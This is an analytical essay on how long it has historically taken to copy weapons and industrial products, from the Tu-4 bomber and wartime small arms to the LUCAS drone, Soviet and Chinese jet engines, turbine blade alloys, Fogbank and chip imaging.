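A fairer comparison is with the time the Soviet Union would have needed to develop a similar bomber without copying. Tupolev was already designing one, the "64". Smithsonian dates the start of the project to January 1945, and Duffy and Kandalov to 1944. Tupolev thought it could beat the B-29 in range and payload, and he was reluctant to give it up. But by mid-1945 the "64" was behind schedule and lacked essential navigation and bombing equipment. Soviet industry would have had to develop that equipment for either aircraft, and that work is what delayed the Tu-4. With the B-29, suppliers at least had working examples to work from. I suspect the "64" would have taken longer, though nobody can know.

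### Priority, licences and the effect on industry

The government gave the Tu-4 project nearly all the resources it could. It cancelled the Kazan factory's other work and transferred the staff of two other design offices to the project. The factory set up three new workshops, re-equipped thirteen and moved 2,200 machines. At the peak, 675 engineers worked on production methods and tooling. People worked 12 to 14 hours a day, and in the worst periods some had one day off a month.

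Fear was part of this. Tupolev had been a prisoner until 1941, and he and his staff knew what failure might bring. It's hard to say how much time the threats saved. They surely made officials answer letters, but they also encouraged people to avoid responsibility. For example, the air force agreed that the newer radio was better but would not formally consent to it, and settled for a written assurance from Tupolev's bureau. A firm copying a rival's product would have had much less labour, and probably less such paperwork.

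The Soviet Union also started with much American technology that it had obtained legally. Besides the Wright engines, it had a licence-built version of the DC-3 airliner, and Lend-Lease had given its pilots and mechanics years of experience with American bombers. Tupolev's deputy on the project, Dmitry Markov, had worked on Soviet adaptations of an American aircraft. The 23-month figure does not include the time spent building this absorptive capacity.

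The Tu-4 project created a good deal of new capacity. Zasypkin and colleagues credit it with the first Soviet multi-crew pressurised cabins, airborne radar for navigation and bombing, remotely controlled gun turrets, and new alloys, synthetic materials and riveting methods. The suppliers learned along with the aircraft factories. Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet space program, later used Tupolev's system of making a senior official in each ministry answerable for deliveries.

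## Simple weapons and drones, where shape is most of the design

The Tu-4 took almost four years from the first captured bomber to the first accepted copy, but copiers of simpler weapons have sometimes needed less than a year. A submachine gun has a few dozen parts, so a small team can measure all of them in days. Any country with an arms industry already makes suitable steel. The designers of cheap weapons usually allow loose fits, so a copier who misjudges how much a part's dimensions can vary will often still get a gun that fires.

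A short service life also makes a weapon easier to copy. The American LUCAS attack drone, a copy of an Iranian one, can probably stay in the air for about six hours and isn't meant to come back, so even the short-lived engines of the first Tu-4 would have lasted long enough for it. A weapon with a short life needs only short tests, so a failed test delays the work by days.

### Four wartime copies

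The dates below are approximate, because armies seldom recorded when somebody first put a captured weapon on a workbench.

| Copy | Copier had specimens | Copy in production or in use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Panzerschreck, after the American bazooka | By February 1943 | Autumn 1943 | About 8 months |
| German 120 mm mortar, after the Soviet one | Second half of 1941 | About January 1943 | 12 to 18 months |
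| German Sten guns, after the British one | By August 1942 | Late 1944 | Over 2 years |
| British fuel can, after the German one | Spring 1940 | Early 1943, in large numbers | Almost 3 years |

The two simplest objects took the longest to copy. One was the Sten gun, which Britain designed around the start of 1941 to be as cheap as possible. German troops had captured Stens by the Dieppe raid of August 1942, but Germany had a better submachine gun and no reason to copy a worse one. By late 1944 it was short of weapons, and the arms firm Mauser made close copies, around 10,000 by most estimates, within a few months. A further simplified version followed in early 1945. The delay was about two years from capture, but probably only weeks from the decision to copy.

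The German fuel can, which the British nicknamed the jerrycan, is a stranger case because the British badly needed it. Their army was carrying petrol in thin tins that leaked much of it in the desert. It had come across the German can in Norway in 1940, but British-made copies did not reach North Africa in the millions until early 1943. Most of that time must have gone on deciding to switch and equipping factories, since there is very little to work out about a can's design.

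American army engineers, who also had a German can to examine, kept its size, shape and handles but joined the metal differently. Their version was more likely to leak, and soldiers needed a spanner to open it and a funnel to pour from it. The engineers could see the German seam, so they had chosen not to copy the production method that made the original good.

Germany moved faster on the bazooka, a rocket launcher that a soldier fires at tanks from the shoulder. American troops took it into battle in North Africa in November 1942, and German forces had captured some by February 1943. Some accounts say they had already taken others from Soviet troops, who received them as American aid. Germany's version, the Panzerschreck, reached its units that autumn. It fired an 88 mm rocket, compared with the bazooka's 60 mm. Germany needed only eight months because its engineers had started developing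 a rocket of that size, for a small wheeled launcher, before anyone captured a bazooka. They took mainly the idea of a light tube from the Americans.

Copying didn't obviously save time here. The US Army first saw the bazooka demonstrated in May 1942, six months before troops used it in battle. A product this simple is also quick to design, so the copier mainly gains the knowledge that the idea works.

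The mortar is the closest of the four to ordinary industrial copying. The German army encountered the Soviet 120 mm mortar after invading in June 1941, liked it, and at first used the ones it captured. Germany began producing its own close copy around the start of 1943. The captured mortars probably made copying somewhat less urgent.

### A missile with a seeker

The K-13, the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder, had to find a moving aircraft by its heat and steer towards it. That made it much harder to copy than a mortar, though the Sidewinder was simple for a guided missile.

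Accounts differ on how long China kept the missile that stuck in one of its MiGs on 28 September 1958. The copy, the K-13, entered service in small numbers in 1960 or 1961, depending on the account, two to three years after the hit. The mass-produced version, the K-13A, followed in about 1962. As with the Tu-4, a fair part of the delay came after the first working copies.

The Soviet Union already made air-to-air missiles, and the K-13 came from the design bureau of Ivan Toropov, whose team had copied the B-29's gun-aiming system. Stig Wennerström, a Swedish officer who spied for Moscow, reportedly also passed on documents about the Sidewinder, although Soviet accounts credit only the missile from China. If the reports are right, the K-13 wasn't copied from the missile alone, and two to three years would be too short an estimate for a team with nothing but the object.

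### An American copy of an Iranian drone

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian drone with triangular wings and a propeller that flies to a target and explodes. Russia has launched thousands of them at Ukraine. The American copy, LUCAS (the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), comes from SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona. An American official quoted in TWZ's *U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East As A Warning To Iran* (2025) said the military got hold of a Shahed and reverse-engineered it, and that the resulting drone "pretty much follows the Shahed design".

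LUCAS is smaller than the Shahed, though. It appears to be an armed version of the FLM 136, a SpektreWorks target drone. TWZ lists the FLM 136 with a payload of 40 pounds and a range of up to 444 miles, compared with 88 pounds and about 1,242 miles for the Shahed. TWZ warns that the armed version's performance may differ. If it doesn't, LUCAS is a functional equivalent for shorter distances, and matching the Shahed's range and payload might have taken longer.

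The later dates are well established. The Pentagon displayed LUCAS on 16 July 2025. The drones were at a base in the Middle East by 23 November, and on 3 December US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, announced its first squadron of them. They were first used in combat on 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes on Iran, and *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) reported it that day. SpektreWorks had already built the drone by July 2025, so the seven months from the display to the strikes, which the U.S. Army has advertised as a triumph of speed, do not include the time it took to develop it.

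Another popular figure, 18 months, comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who spoke at the July display. According to the Defense Department's *Pentagon to Increase Low-Cost Drone Production in U.S* (2025), he said the 18 prototypes on show had gone "from concept to development" in 18 months on average. Army Recognition's *US develops LUCAS kamikaze drone to surpass Iranian Shahed-136* (2025) changed this to "from concept to readiness in as little as eighteen months" for all the drones, which is a different claim. Michael gave no separate figure for LUCAS, and the average across 18 projects doesn't show how long LUCAS took.

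### When the American clock started

Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official until 2024 who pushed for the project, is the best witness on its early stages. He told Altman (2026), in *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon*, that the United States first obtained a Shahed from Ukraine in "early 2024 essentially" and that the proposal reached him that May. A *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima says LUCAS won a place in a Pentagon drone program in 2024 while still a mock-up, ahead of more mature rivals. The article says it took less than two years to go from blueprint to battle-ready drone.

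Other officials say the military got its specimen earlier. After the squadron went to the Middle East, one told Good Morning America that the military had obtained the Shahed "several years ago". Alhurra relays a similar account from a Pentagon official who told CNN that the work began as a study of the Iranian drone and only later became a redesign. According to Techtime's *Israeli Concept, Iranian Drone, American Copy* (2026), the specimen came from the Middle East, the Pentagon gave it to SpektreWorks to build a realistic practice target for air-defence crews, and the military liked the target enough to buy it as a weapon.

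These accounts could all be true if the United States had more than one Shahed. Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, also thinks the weapon is most likely an armed FLM 136. A target drone has to look and fly like the drone it imitates, so building one covers most of the shape stage and much of the flight testing. If SpektreWorks had a target flying before May 2024, the weapon project inherited that work, but the mock-up suggests that SpektreWorks may not have had one flying by then.

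The table gives the possible delays in months, taking "early 2024" as February. The first row starts when Ukrainian forces recovered a Shahed-136 near Kupiansk, the first publicly documented wreck in Ukraine. The United States could hardly have got one from Ukraine much sooner, though it might have got one elsewhere.

| Clock starts at | To the display (July 2025) | To the base in the Middle East (November 2025) | To first combat (February 2026) |
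|---|---|---|---|
| First documented wreck in Ukraine (September 2022) | 34 | 38 | 41 |
| Specimen from Ukraine, per Horowitz (early 2024) | 17 | 21 | 24 |
| Proposal reaches Horowitz (May 2024) | 14 | 18 | 21 |

The May 2024 row is the closest comparison to the Tu-4's 23 months from order to first flight, but it isn't very close. It starts from a proposal rather than an order and ends at LUCAS's first public display rather than its first flight, which would be a better milestone.

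Much of the longer delay seems to have come from a lack of interest. Horowitz recalls no real opposition, but says nobody had planned to spend money on such a weapon. It needed tens of millions of dollars, a small sum for the Pentagon, yet getting the money still meant persuading officials up to the deputy secretary of defense. Officials also told the *Wall Street Journal* that the rapid deployment depended on a decision in August 2025 to drop the military's usual requirements process. An engineering team can do little about delays like these.

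LUCAS was used in combat before it was mass-produced. On 17 March 2026, more than two weeks after the first strikes, mass production was still a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). The government owns the design, so it can hire several manufacturers at once. A former official told the *Wall Street Journal* that there would be five, each set up to make 300 drones a month. By 4 November, the military had sent its Middle East forces over 1,300 one-way attack drones that year, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). That is about 130 delivered a month across all types, compared with the 1,500 a month planned for LUCAS alone.

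Robots may eventually make some of the airframes. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports that Machina, a California robotics company, has a $9 million contract to prove that it can build LUCAS drones at remote locations. The company estimates that one robotic cell can make an airframe in two to five days, according to UA.News' *Machina receives $9 million for containerized production of LUCAS airframes*. At that speed, a manufacturer would need 20 to 50 cells to make 300 airframes a month, not counting engines and electronics. Machina's half-scale model also had trouble staying stable in crosswinds. The company moved the engine, and its chief executive said the next version might take up to three months to develop, much longer than a cell needs to form an airframe.

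### Russia bought the design instead

Russia received its first Iranian-made Shaheds in mid-August 2022, and its forces were using them in Ukraine within about a month. About two months after that, a Russian delegation went to Iran to finalise a $1.75 billion deal to make the drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. CSIS, a Washington research institute, gives these dates in *From Shahed to Geran*, its study of the Geran, Russia's version of the drone.

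This was licensed production, and at first the Alabuga plant did little more than assemble components sent from Iran. Its first drones were nearly identical to the imported ones. According to Long War Journal's *More Evidence That Russia’s Making Iranian Drones*, photographs in a Ukrainian outlet in 2023 showed what looked like a Russian-made Shahed. A second plant, in Izhevsk, started production that year and replaced many of the Iranian parts with Russian and Chinese ones.

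So Russian factories were turning out drones roughly a year after the first delivery, and probably sooner after the deal. The Americans needed at least 14 months to get from a proposal to a drone they could show. The gap is smaller than one might expect, given that Russia had drawings, parts and a $1.75 billion deal. The imports mattered more to Russia than the gap, because it could fight with the Iranian drones while it built the factory. Ukrainian military intelligence believed that over 1,000 had arrived by March 2023, while the White House put the number at over 400 that May.

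Output later grew far beyond the first plan. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Alabuga aimed to supply 6,000 drones by September 2025. By early 2026, according to Ukrainian government data in the *Wall Street Journal* article, Russia was launching about 4,000 modified Shaheds a month, which would use up Alabuga's original target about every six weeks. Launches are an imperfect measure of Alabuga's production, because a military can stockpile drones and the total includes those made at Izhevsk.

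That is about 30 times the rate at which American forces in the Middle East received attack drones in 2026. Copying can explain little of the difference. Russia had been building factories since about the end of 2022 for a war that used up everything they made, while the United States had spent tens of millions of dollars on a weapon that hadn't yet seen combat.

Russian engineers also changed the drone repeatedly. The dates CSIS gives mostly suggest a cycle of months, though it describes the cycle as one of weeks rather than years. Drones with a new eight-element antenna, which resists the jamming of satellite navigation, were flying by January 2025. A 16-element antenna appeared by March, and a different 16-element arrangement three months later. Some changes took longer. Somebody taped a mobile-phone modem to a drone's tail fin in November 2023, but nearly all Gerans carried a standard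 version only by June 2025.

Each of these was added to an unchanged airframe, but speed was harder to add. Iran's jet-powered version appeared over Ukraine in January 2024, and about a year later Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was setting up its own production line for a jet version. The old airframe couldn't take the strain of sharp turns at the new speed, so Russian engineers had to design new ones, which appeared in 2026. By August, Russia had reportedly stopped making the earlier jet model.

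### Why these times don't carry over to complex products

A product with a hundred times as many parts as the Sten or LUCAS can take longer even with a hundred times as many people. The Tu-4 project had plenty of people and still had to wait for a few difficult instruments. Simple weapons contain few such items, or the copier can buy them. The Shahed's piston engine is an Iranian copy of a German one, and when Russia wanted an alternative, it could choose between two Chinese copies of the same design. The Pentagon likewise described the drones it displayed in July 2025 as made from off-the-shelf components. None of these programs had to work out how to make a satellite receiver or a computer chip from scratch.

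Users also accept lower performance from a cheap weapon. Horowitz calls LUCAS accurate but "pretty easy to shoot down", and Ukraine intercepted 97 percent of Gerans in May 2024. An air force can accept such losses when each drone costs about $35,000, the price Stone, Jeans and Roulette (2026) report for LUCAS, but nobody would accept a similar failure rate in airliners or power-station turbines. LUCAS also hasn't faced the jamming of satellite navigation that American officers expect in a war with China. An electronic-warfare expert told the *Wall Street Journal* that there was no meaningful jamming of this kind in the Middle East.

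The fastest cases also come from countries that already had the expertise to absorb the technology. Germany had rockets before it saw a bazooka, and the United States had been building drones for decades before it took apart a Shahed. Their copying times are a poor guide to how long it takes to copy a part that even an experienced industry finds hard to make. After four years of reworking the Geran, Russia still fits its jet-powered versions with engines from a Chinese company.

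## Jet engines and the problem of unknown materials

The Chinese engine in a Russian jet drone has to last for one flight, while a fighter's engine has to last for hundreds of hours. China has depended on Russia for many of its fighter engines. Engines have generally been harder to copy than the rest of the aircraft, mainly because a few of their parts work in very hot gas.

A jet engine draws in air and squeezes it with a compressor. Burning fuel heats the air in the combustion chambers, and the hot gas rushes out through a turbine, a bladed wheel that drives the compressor. The blades have to spin in this gas. At 14,700 revolutions a minute, the full speed of one early Soviet engine, a 100-gram blade 20 centimetres from the axis would pull outwards on the wheel with a force of nearly five tonnes, about 48,000 times its own weight.

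### Creep, and what a chemical analysis leaves out

Hot metal creeps, meaning it stretches slowly under a steady load that it could easily bear for a few minutes. A creeping blade grows longer until it rubs against the casing or breaks. Designers can't leave a wide gap to prevent rubbing, because gas that leaks past the blade tips does no work.

Creep is one of the main limits on an engine's service life, the number of hours it can run safely. Air forces often quote the time between overhauls instead, which is shorter because an engine can return to service after mechanics replace its worn blades.

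Engineers estimate the effect of temperature with a rule of thumb called the Larson–Miller relation. For a given load, the quantity

P = T × (20 + log₁₀ t)

stays the same, where T is the metal's temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and t is the number of hours until it breaks. Suppose a blade lasts 100 hours at 750 °C, so that P is about 22,500. At 770 °C the same blade lasts only 38 hours, and at 790 °C about 15. A substitute alloy that tolerates 40 degrees less than the original would lose roughly as much life, though it might pass an ordinary strength test at room temperature.

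In the 1940s, British metallurgists developed Nimonic 80, the blade alloy that Soviet engineers later tried to match. It is mostly nickel, with about 20% chromium and a little titanium and aluminium. As with steel, knowing the composition isn't enough to reproduce the alloy. Its strength at high temperature comes from tiny particles that the titanium and aluminium form with the nickel, and the size and spacing of these particles depend on the heat treatment. For a later version, Nimonic 80A, a standard recipe is eight hours at 1,080 °C and then sixteen hours at 700 °C. A copier who guesses these figures badly gets a metal that has the right composition but wears out quickly. The copier can check a guess by examining the particles in the original under a powerful microscope, but still has to find the recipe by trial.

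How a heat-resistant nickel alloy is melted also matters, because the titanium and aluminium in it react with air. VIAM, the Soviet institute that identified the B-29's metals, melted its first such alloys in open furnaces. According to VIAM's 2012 history of its alloys, the institute's first vacuum furnace dates to the mid-1950s.

Modern blades are even harder to make. According to the newsletter writer Aakash in *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”*, users expect a high-pressure turbine blade to last about 30,000 hours. Molten metal normally cools into many crystals, and blades used to crack along the boundaries between them. Manufacturers now solidify the metal from one end of the mould, and a spiral passage lets only one crystal through, so the finished blade is a single crystal. A copier can use X-rays to confirm this, but not to learn how fast the original manufacturer cooled the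 mould or how many bad blades it threw away.

Aakash estimates that 50–70% of the blades cast by established manufacturers are good, and that a newcomer's yield would stay in the low tens of percent for years. To get 100 good blades, a factory has to cast 167 at a 60% yield and 667 at a 15% yield. Aakash thinks the most valuable know-how concerns the trace elements that prevent failures under long loads, and which setting to change when too many castings fail. It can take months to learn whether one change has helped.

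### The Derwent and the Nene

Soviet engineers had already practised on German jet engines. In 1945, the engine designer Vladimir Klimov received captured Jumo 004s, and his staff measured the parts and finished their drawings in less than a month. They did not know how much variation the Germans had allowed, for example in the gap between the blades and the casing, and making the engine took much longer. Klimov copied the engine exactly at first, so that the factory learned how to make it, and improved it only afterwards.

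In 1946, Rolls-Royce put two better engines on sale, the Derwent V and the larger Nene. According to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020), the Soviet government authorised the purchase that June. In December, Klimov toured British factories with the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan and a metallurgist, S. T. Kishkin. The secret order to copy both engines came on 15 February 1947, five weeks before the first ten Derwents left England.

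According to a popular story, the visitors collected metal shavings on their shoes at Rolls-Royce so that Soviet laboratories could analyse the alloy. MAPS Air Museum's *Kilmov VK 1F* (2024) repeats the story without a source. Even if it's true, the shavings would have saved little time. Laboratories could have used them to find the alloy's composition, which they could also get from whole engines a few months later, but not to find out how a finished blade had been heat-treated.

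Technical documents were probably more useful. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says that the Soviet Union received them with the engines. Placha Hetman says that it had no licence and that its intelligence services obtained them. In both accounts the Soviet Union had documents as well as engines, so a team with only the engines might have needed longer.

The Derwent copy, the RD-500, first ran on 31 December 1947, ten and a half months after the order. Klimov's staff had produced metric drawings and analysed the British materials fairly quickly. Finding a substitute for Nimonic 80 was harder, and the alloy they chose, KhN 80T, withstood the heat but crept too much.

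The first serious fault was in the combustion chambers, which cracked because fuel burned unevenly. This apparently happened because the Soviet engineers had changed the fuel system. They fixed the problem by September 1948, when the RD-500 passed its 100-hour state test, 19 months after the order.

The blades continued to give trouble after the engine was accepted. Inspectors rejected about 30% of them because the crystals in the metal had re-formed during manufacture. Workers had to adjust up to 40% of the early engines individually before delivery. In service, the blades stretched dangerously, and the engines rarely reached 100 hours between overhauls, compared with 125 for the British originals. Measuring the time only up to acceptance therefore leaves out most of the materials problem.

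Production of the RD-500 improved quickly, evidently before anyone had learned to make the engine last. Each engine took 20,000 hours of labour in 1947, 7,900 by November 1948 and about 4,700 by March 1949, close to the target of 4,000. The main factory built 97 engines in 1948 and 462 in 1949, and a second factory, in Kazan, added 300.

Rolls-Royce first ran the Nene in October 1944, less than six months after starting its design, and the Derwent V was a scaled-down Nene. Copying the Derwent took longer than that, but Rolls-Royce already had years of experience with jet engines, and the Soviet Union's own attempt, the TR-1, had failed. Alexei Shakhurin, the wartime head of the Soviet aircraft industry, thought a new engine normally took five to seven years. By that standard, copying the Derwent saved at least three years.

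### The VK-1

The RD-45, a copy of the Nene, at first had the same problems as the RD-500. Placha Hetman writes that an RD-45 powered the MiG-15 fighter on its first flight, on 30 December 1947. But he dates the first delivery of Nenes to that November, so the prototype almost certainly flew on a British-built engine.

In December 1948, 22 months after the order, the Soviet government authorised production of a modified version, the VK-1. AAMA (2026), a Spanish aviation heritage group, reports that the VK-1 could run for only 25 hours between overhauls, a fifth as long as the Derwent. An engine flown 25 hours a month would need an overhaul every month. An air force can put up with that if its factories supply enough engines, and Soviet factories eventually built more than 9,500.

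AAMA attributes the redesign to trouble with the metals, while the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Russian VK-1 Jet* describes it only as an improvement, with larger combustion chambers and turbine blades to handle more air. Both explanations are plausible. The VK-1 produced 19% more thrust than the Nene but was 20% heavier. It turned more slowly, at about 11,600 revolutions a minute instead of 12,300, which reduces the outward pull at a given distance from the axis by about 11%. That would have helped an engineer who had to use a weaker alloy.

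Soviet metallurgists kept developing blade alloys for decades after they had finished copying the engines. VIAM's first mass-produced casting alloys for blades came in the 1960s. Casting made it possible to put cooling passages inside the blade, and the working temperature rose by 200 °C. Alloys for single-crystal blades followed in the 1970s and 1980s. VIAM claims that Western countries adopted cast blades five years after it did, while Aakash puts Soviet and Russian engines consistently a decade behind Western ones. VIAM's account of its own work deserves some suspicion, but they could both be right, because Aakash is comparing whole engines rather than blades.

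### The Spey, which China licensed

In 1975 China bought a licence to make the Rolls-Royce Spey Mk 202, the engine in Britain's Phantom fighters. The Spey is a turbofan, which sends some of its air around the hot core to save fuel. Aakash writes that China expected to be producing it within a decade, but that large-scale production of the Chinese version, the WS-9, did not begin until 2013. That was 38 years after China bought the licence, whereas the Soviet Union took about two years with the engines it copied without one.

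Some sources instead date the first fully Chinese version to 2003. Both dates could be right if an engine with only Chinese parts was approved in 2003 and production in quantity began in 2013. Neither date is well documented, and even 2003 means a delay of 28 years.

The licence presumably included the specifications for the blades, so unknown materials can't explain much of this. Aakash blames the lack of suppliers. To make the whole engine at home, China needed its own producers of alloys, components and machine tools, and it still buys much of its heavy tooling abroad, mostly from Germany. Rolls-Royce could teach a factory to make the parts it made itself, but it could hardly license the technology of its hundreds of suppliers.

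China also had little reason to hurry. The Xi'an factory reportedly assembled a few Speys around 1980, largely from British parts, and then work nearly stopped. The aircraft that needed the engine, the JH-7 fighter-bomber, did not fly until 1988, and it could use imported Speys. Few people were probably working on the problem for much of the 28 or 38 years.

### What the WS-10 copied

The WS-10 had a clearer purpose, to replace the Russian engines in China's fighters. Work began at Shenyang in 1986. Earlier that decade, China had bought a few CFM56s, airliner engines made by General Electric of the United States and Snecma of France. Most Western accounts say Shenyang's engineers modelled the WS-10's core on the CFM56's. The core is the high-pressure compressor, the combustion chamber and the turbine that drives the compressor.

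Anyone who could reproduce the core of the CFM56, an airliner engine, would have a good start on a fighter engine. General Electric had originally developed that core for the engine of the B-1 bomber, and it used a related core in a fighter engine, the F110.

The rest of the WS-10 must have come from elsewhere, because an airliner engine has a large fan that sends most of the air around the core, while a fighter needs a small fan and an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for short bursts of thrust. According to some accounts, these parts and the control system show Russian influence, since China received the Russian AL-31F engine with its Su-27 fighters from 1992. Chinese accounts usually describe the WS-10 as a domestic design.

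These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An engine can have a borrowed core with new parts around it, and matching the two would still take a great deal of original work. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how closely the WS-10's core follows the CFM56's. The late date is only weak evidence against a simple copy, because even if the Chinese engineers had reproduced every dimension exactly, they would still have had to discover how to make the blades.

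China approved the WS-10A design at the end of 2005. In April 2009, the head of the state aviation company, Lin Zuoming, publicly complained about the engine's quality. According to a widely repeated report from 2010, the WS-10A ran for only 30 hours before it needed refurbishing, compared with 400 for the AL-31. The 30-hour figure may describe the worst engines rather than the typical one, but Lin's complaint makes a serious shortfall believable.

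The WS-10 became usable in fighters in 2009 at the earliest, 23 years after work began. Writers often give 2009 as the date itself, but the J-11B still relied on imported Russian engines in 2011, and Saunders and Wiseman say the same of China's other modern fighter, the J-10. Some J-11Bs probably had Chinese engines by then, but too few to end the dependence.

### Chinese engines up to 2026

The gap has narrowed since then. Narayanan (July 2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, an analysis for the defence publisher Janes, reported progress but found that China still relied heavily on Russian engines for its front-line fighters, bombers and large transports. He said the main obstacle was probably reliability.

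Narayanan attributes much of the recent gains to a change of policy. In 2016, China made engines a national priority in its five-year plan and merged its scattered manufacturers into one state company, AECC, with 27 subsidiaries and institutes. Its industry also began to rely more on its own research. Narayanan doubts that its earlier reverse engineering of foreign engines had helped much.

Aakash goes further, saying that reverse engineering adds little because the difficulty is making good parts consistently, not making one. That argument is persuasive for today's engines, but the Soviet copies are a counterexample. In 1947, even the British engines needed an overhaul after 125 hours, and an air force could still use a copy that lasted 25. A modern engine that lasted a fifth as long as its rivals would be much harder to accept, especially in an airliner.

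China's most advanced fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 with Russian engines and later switched to an older Chinese type. The engine intended for it, the WS-15, entered production in 2023, about 30 years after its development began. China claims the WS-15 produces 18.4 tonnes of thrust, compared with 15.9 for the F119 in the American F-22. But thrust is easier to demonstrate than durability, and China publishes little about accidents or maintenance, so outsiders can't yet judge how long a WS-15 lasts. Aakash estimates that the engine planned for China's other stealth fighter, the J-35A, is still about five years from production.

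The civil program is further behind. China began developing the CJ-1000A for its C919 airliner in 2009 and planned to produce it by 2015. Prototypes appeared in 2017 and flight tests began in 2023. Aakash does not expect China to certify the engine before 2027 or use it on the C919 before 2030. The C919 now flies with engines from CFM, the joint venture that made the CFM56 engines China bought in the 1980s.

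### Dividing up the delays

| Engine | Clock starts at | Design accepted or approved | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD-500, from the Derwent | Order to copy, February 1947 | September 1948 (19 months) | Main year of production, 1949 |
| VK-1, from the Nene | Order to copy, February 1947 | Production authorised December 1948 (22 months) | More than 9,500 built in all |
| WS-9, from the Spey | Licence, 1975 | About 2003 (28 years) | Large-scale production, 2013 (38 years) |
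| WS-10, core reportedly from the CFM56 | Start of development, 1986 | End of 2005 (19 years) | Usable in fighters, 2009 at the earliest (23 years) |

Measuring and drawing the parts accounted for very little of any of these delays. For the RD-500, Soviet engineers finished the drawings and the chemical analysis quickly, so the search for an alloy probably took some of the ten and a half months before the first run. The combustion chambers, which the engineers had made worse themselves, account for most of the eight and a half months that followed. The materials problem led more to engines that wore out early than to delays, because the government was willing to accept such engines.

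I think almost none of the delay with the Spey was due to unknown materials, and the rest was due to missing suppliers and lack of urgency. Nobody has published enough to say which of those two mattered more.

The WS-10's development time is the hardest to divide by cause. Narayanan links reliability to materials, components, design and manufacturing together, and a blade that fails after 30 hours could point to a fault in any of them. Most of the 19 years before approval were spent designing an engine, which someone copying a complete specimen would not have had to do. The four or more years between approval and use in fighters better show how long an experienced industry can spend on materials and production methods when it already has a working engine.

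## Production methods that the object does not show

A factory makes many choices that affect how well a product works, and some of them leave no trace in the product that a copier can easily measure. This problem is common, and turbine blades are an extreme case of it.

A glued joint between two aluminium panels lasts only if the workshop first strips the grease and loose oxide off the metal and applies the glue before the surface gets dirty again. A copier who saws through the joint finds aluminium and glue, which a laboratory can identify, but the only sign of the cleaning is an oxide film too thin to see without an electron microscope. If the copier skips the cleaning, the new joint may pass its first strength test and then come apart after a year in the damp.

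The order of the production steps can be just as hard to recover. Hardening slightly distorts a steel part, so a factory may cut it a little too large, harden it and then grind it to size, which removes the marks of the earlier cutting. Operator skill leaves even less evidence in the object. In *Why China has not Caught up yet*, Gilli and Gilli report that shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90% of full productivity, and nobody could learn what those workers know by inspecting a hull. Impurities give the copier too much information, because a laboratory may find dozens of trace elements in a sample without any hint of which ones matter.

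The copier can always experiment, but a process with ten settings and three plausible values for each has 59,049 possible recipes. A workshop testing five a week would need more than two centuries to try them all. In practice, experienced people rule out nearly all of the recipes before they start and vary several settings at once. Newcomers have to run more trials.

### Fogbank

Even the original maker of a material can lose the recipe. Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. Its composition and purpose are secret. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and needed more when it began refurbishing the warheads in 2000.

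GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Congress's investigators, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, had few records of how Fogbank was made. Almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a pilot plant for small test quantities remained.

NNSA knew all this in 2000. It planned to build a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, and to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. But the new plant started about a year late, partly because NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The pilot plant also did less work than planned, because NNSA moved its money to other warheads for a while. In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. It made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories,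 in an effort called "Code Blue", but still missed its deadline. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a short 2009 history from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, reports that the raw material used in the 1980s contained an impurity that the process needed. Modern cleaning removed it, and the new Fogbank came out wrong. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they thought they were doing might have left it out.

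The delay seems to have come more from opening the plant late than from the lost knowledge. NNSA had allowed 30 months between opening the plant and finishing the first warhead, and the work took about that long. GAO observes that the plant and the warhead were late by almost exactly the same amount. If the plant had opened on time, the relearning might have fitted the schedule.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accordingly blames poor planning and management at least as much as the loss of skilled people. It and Nuclear Watch New Mexico were arguing against people who cited Fogbank as a reason to build new warheads or facilities, so they had a motive to play down the technical difficulty. GAO had no such motive, and its account mostly supports theirs. The program's troubles also continued after the first warhead. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up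 Audit of the National Nuclear Security Administration's W76 Nuclear Warhead Refurbishment* (2012) found it still behind on production and identified unit costs as the problem to fix.

Gilli and Gilli use Fogbank as an example of knowledge that nobody wrote down, and say recovering it took ten years and cost over $90 million. GAO puts the extra costs at $69 million, of which only $22 million went on solving the production problems. The rest was $23 million for developing a substitute material and $24 million for keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby. Gilli and Gilli also credit GAO with concluding that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong, but that line comes from NNSA's report on an earlier warhead. NNSA had nevertheless shelved the easier substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again.

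### What a photograph of a chip leaves out

Computer chips are easy to photograph, although they are very hard to make. An analyst dissolves the package in acid, strips the chip one layer at a time and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. The pictures show the transistors and the wires between them, and further tests show what each layer is made of.

A finished chip doesn't show most of the work that went into making it. To pattern a layer, a factory coats the silicon with a light-sensitive film, projects an image onto the film, develops it, etches or fills the exposed areas and washes away the rest of the film. The finished chip contains none of the film and no direct record of the gases, temperatures and times used, or of the cleaning between steps.

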